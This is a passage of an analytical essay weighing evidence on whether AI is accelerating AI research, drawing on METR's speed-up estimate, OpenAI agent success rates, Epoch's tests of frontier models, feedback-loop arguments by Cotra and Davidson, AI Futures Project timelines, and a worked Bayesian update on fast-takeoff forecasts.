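METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI help would multiply the pace by about 1.7. At the low end of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast, AI help would multiply it by only 1.24. This lower figure would fit the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

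Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and said this information could speed up its competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

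METR's measurement provides little evidence about far transfer. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. AI was also not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers told METR that they saw early signs of such contributions. METR therefore measured people and AI working together, which is very different from a model reflecting on its own work.

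### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at the work researchers give to AI agents. In October, the agents on their own completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code that serves models to users.

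Researchers choose which tasks to hand over to agents, so these rates don't apply to all research. The rates may have risen since March because agents got better, because researchers learned what agents can do, or both. If researchers now give agents harder work than before, the increase understates how much agents have improved.

If monitoring and serving tasks take people about equally long, the gap between 79% and 25% means that task length alone does not determine what a model can do. That matters for Tadepalli's forecast, which assumes that a model can do every research task up to a certain length.

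Given this gap, a company would gain much more from agents that improve at their weakest tasks than from agents that improve only at what they already do well. Suppose a project consists of five hours of monitoring and five hours of writing serving code, and agents save a share of the time on each task equal to their success rate. People would still have to do 4.8 hours of work, so the project would go about twice as fast. Perfect monitoring would raise the speed-up to 2.7 times, while raising the success rate on serving code to the current rate for monitoring would bring it to 4.8 times. The even split is hypothetical, and real agents waste some time when they fail, so actual speed-ups would differ.

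Agents are also expensive. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day, and that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

### How well the strongest models judge their work

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

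*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) included those companies' next models. None of the six models in this round met, on any task, the standard Epoch expects of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. METR's estimate depends on a similar index, so a given rise in that index may correspond to a larger or smaller improvement in useful work.

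In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a serious problem for self-improvement, because a model that selects its own training examples can't learn from better work that it rates poorly. In Qi's experiment, a small model stalled on logic puzzles when it had to rely on its own grading. Epoch's results suggest that much stronger models can still be poor judges when no program can check the answer.

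Epoch's test is small, and people at one organisation set the standard. A model that falls short of it can still be useful, since two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. But the test avoids some problems of ordinary benchmarks. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks tend to favour work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

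### Why a faster pace does not settle the question

A company's pace of progress can increase once without continuing to increase. For example, the company might gain a lot from a much larger model or a better training method, then return to its old pace. It might also keep the faster pace for years. The result would resemble an intelligence explosion only if the pace kept rising.

Suppose an index used to rise by 7.5 points every six months and then rises by 15. These invented figures show what might follow:

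| | First six months | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single jump | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| A faster but steady pace | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| An accelerating pace | 15 | 19 | 23 | 29 |

The first six months look the same in all three cases. After a year, the single jump is easy to recognise, but the other two differ by only four points, which is less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

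The public data fit more than one of these patterns. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump. Mowshowitz thinks the released models alone could support that idea, but the newer unreleased ones rule it out.

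A steady pace can still involve a feedback loop. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubled pace to how much AI must be helping researchers:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each used to supply half of it and compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
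2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work must speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months, researchers might need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's estimate. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because staff may overestimate their own speed-up and the second step depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu found that the available data isn't enough to determine this. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

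The third step also means that AI help must keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace, since the number of human researchers is still growing at about the old rate. If the pace stayed doubled for several years, AI improvements would probably be helping to produce further improvements, but only enough to offset the rising difficulty. Progress would compound in the weak sense that gains did not shrink, but it would not accelerate.

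Showing acceleration would require the pace to rise over several generations of models while computing power and staff grew no faster than before. The increases should also come after researchers have started using a better model. If benchmark scores accelerated but performance on the kind of work Epoch tests did not, the acceleration would be real but narrow.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project assume, in one version of their model, that AI help multiplied the pace of progress by 1.2 in May 2026 and by 1.7 in November. If both figures are right, the effect of AI help grew quickly within six months. But two estimates are a weak basis for a trend, especially when the later one depends on METR's guess about the share due to AI.

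Anthropic's policy makes the same distinction between observing an acceleration and expecting one. Cotra explains that the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration is met if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold, but Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

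### Reasons to expect progress to slow

Nathan Lambert's case for "lossy" self-improvement remains plausible after these measurements. He expected friction to make progress look more linear than exponential, and progress can be faster yet still linear. OpenAI's uneven success rates also support his view that agents can automate only part of the research. But if AI help alone has multiplied the pace by 1.7, friction has so far been weaker than his argument might suggest.

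The writer Ramez Naam argued more than a decade ago that designing a mind twice as capable is probably more than twice as hard. He pointed out that companies such as Intel already used thousands of people and many computers to design better computers. This produced decades of steady improvement, but no explosion. The comparison is imperfect because better AI software can do more of the research itself, while better chips did not give Intel more chip designers. Still, Naam is right that this is not enough for an explosion if each improvement makes the next one too hard to find. Estimates of λ/β, which compare these two effects, are mostly consistent with either an explosion or none.

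*The Goodhart Singularity*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it, takes the view that AI systems improve specifically at what they practise. This view fits the human evidence on transfer and could explain why two models with similar index scores did such different work for Epoch. It is a less convincing reason to expect slow progress in AI research, because developers can have the models practise AI research itself.

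Another argument for slower progress is that a faster research team still needs reliable judgements about its models' answers. Extra copies of a model can't make slow results, such as whether a contract holds up in court, arrive sooner. This argument is strong for work that depends on such results, but not for programming or mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

### Reasons to expect acceleration

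In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson of Forethought (2026) says that METR's findings moved him strongly towards the view that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately towards the view that progress will keep accelerating after it does. His earlier estimates treated an intelligence explosion as possible but not certain.

He divides the feedback loop into three stages:

| Stage | What Davidson concludes from the evidence |
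|---|---|
| More capable models provide more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour increases total research effort | Stronger than he had thought, but a shortage of computing power could still limit it |
| More effort produces more capable models | A little stronger than he had thought |

The second stage matters most for the dispute over bottlenecks. If experiments strictly limited research, extra labour would have made little difference unless compute also grew faster. METR found that progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, so Davidson rules out the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. But a bottleneck could still appear later, and some new algorithms may work only at scales companies have not yet reached.

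Davidson's argument depends on METR being right that AI produced most of the speed-up. Someone who doubts this can reject his conclusion about the first stage, but Davidson points out that they must then explain the extra progress another way, perhaps by concluding that research effort produces more improvement than people had thought. Either explanation would make the loop look stronger than before. A third possibility is that progress sped up less than METR's main estimate suggests, as the figure of 1.4 for all developers might indicate.

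Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. But her calculation of how much AI helps researchers today does not show that the help will keep growing fast enough for that.

### Forecasts as of November 2026

The AI Futures Project published the most specific forecasts on November 10. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and colleagues now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They mean AI so good that a company would rather depend on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

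The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, a range that covers their different views.

Several methods went into the forecast for the AI researcher:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste, or judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
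| Extending the growth in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending what staff say about their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods behind them are not independent. Most use METR's estimate or information from Anthropic, so one mistake could affect several of them. The February date also moves later when the model includes the smaller speed-up assumed for May.

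The forecasts changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, then gave a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. Even his version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November.

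Such a surprising result is a good reason to doubt the old model, but not in itself a reason to expect an explosion, because a steady doubling of the pace would have surprised the group just as much.

The record of *AI 2027* is mixed. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that figure to about 75% after seeing data up to July. But they and their colleagues think the acceleration due to AI is now five months ahead of the scenario. Both could be true if most of the acceleration is recent. If it isn't, the discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about the 1.7 figure.

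Davidson is less confident than the AI Futures Project and thinks the question of accelerating progress could go either way. He still expects AI progress to become two to three times as fast if companies automate AI research, even without a runaway loop. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

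### A worked update

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far new evidence should move a forecast. In terms of odds, it is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the forecast is right, divided by its probability if the forecast is wrong. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose someone gives a 30% chance of a fast takeoff and has not yet considered the evidence about transfer and reflection. They then decide that the evidence had a 72% chance of turning out as it did if a fast takeoff is coming, and a 90% chance if it is not. The update is:

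1. The old odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.429.
2. The likelihood ratio is 0.72/0.90, or 0.8.
3. The new odds are 0.429 × 0.8, or 0.343.
4. The new probability is 0.343/1.343, or about 26%.

This evidence changes takeoff forecasts only slightly because it would be about equally likely whether or not AI was about to improve rapidly. Brain-training trials would have found little far transfer either way, so they matter only if AI systems learn much as people do. The experiments on AI are more direct evidence, but gains from self-criticism could level off even while companies make rapid progress by training new models.

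A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to ruling out a fifth of the probability assigned to fast takeoff. Suppose 6 of the 30 percentage points are for a takeoff that comes from reflection alone, and 24 are for all other kinds of fast takeoff. If the evidence rules out the first kind and has no bearing on the others, 24 points remain. Adding the 70 points for no fast takeoff gives 94, and 24/94 is again about 26%.

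The same calculation gives larger changes for people who rely more on reflection:

| Share of the 30% that depends on reflection alone | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 30% |
| One fifth | 0.8 | 26% |
| Half | 0.5 | 18% |
| Four fifths | 0.2 | 8% |

These figures are upper limits on the change, because the evidence does not completely rule out a takeoff from reflection alone. Many of the experiments used small models or ran for only a few rounds. If the evidence only halved the chance of such a takeoff, someone who had attributed a fifth of their 30% forecast to it would lower the forecast to 28%.

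METR's findings can outweigh this update. Someone who thought the findings were twice as likely in a world heading for a fast takeoff would double the odds, raising the probability from 26% to 41%. Someone who thought the findings were equally likely under a steady faster pace would stay at 26%. The choice between these depends on what a faster pace shows, which is disputed. Anyone whose original 30% already took account of these results should not count them again.

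### Which forecasts should move more

Forecasters should lower their takeoff forecasts most if they expect one model to keep improving by criticising its own answers, or by training on answers that only it has judged. Both processes levelled off in experiments, and neither adds information from outside. Forecasters should also lower them, but by less, if they expect agents to endlessly rewrite the code around an unchanged model. Hyperagents learned improvement skills that worked in a new subject, but their progress levelled off too.

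Forecasters should also assign a lower probability to equally rapid progress in all kinds of work. A forecast that AI will soon automate every white-collar job combines two predictions, that AI will take over AI research and that its abilities will then spread to other white-collar work. If someone gives the first an 80% chance by a certain date, and the second a 60% chance if the first happens, the combined chance is 48%. If evidence of narrow gains lowers the second figure to 45%, the combined chance falls to 36%, while the chance that AI takes over AI research stays at 80%.

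The second figure should not fall too far, because better training methods can spread the gains without far transfer. But delays will probably be longer in jobs where good examples are scarce or results take years.

Forecasts of faster progress in programming, mathematics and measurable parts of AI research should hardly change, because near transfer may be enough there. Forecasts that depend mainly on more computing power or on training larger models should also hardly change. Davidson's expectation that automated research would make progress two to three times as fast needs almost no change either, since it does not require each improvement to make the next one come sooner.
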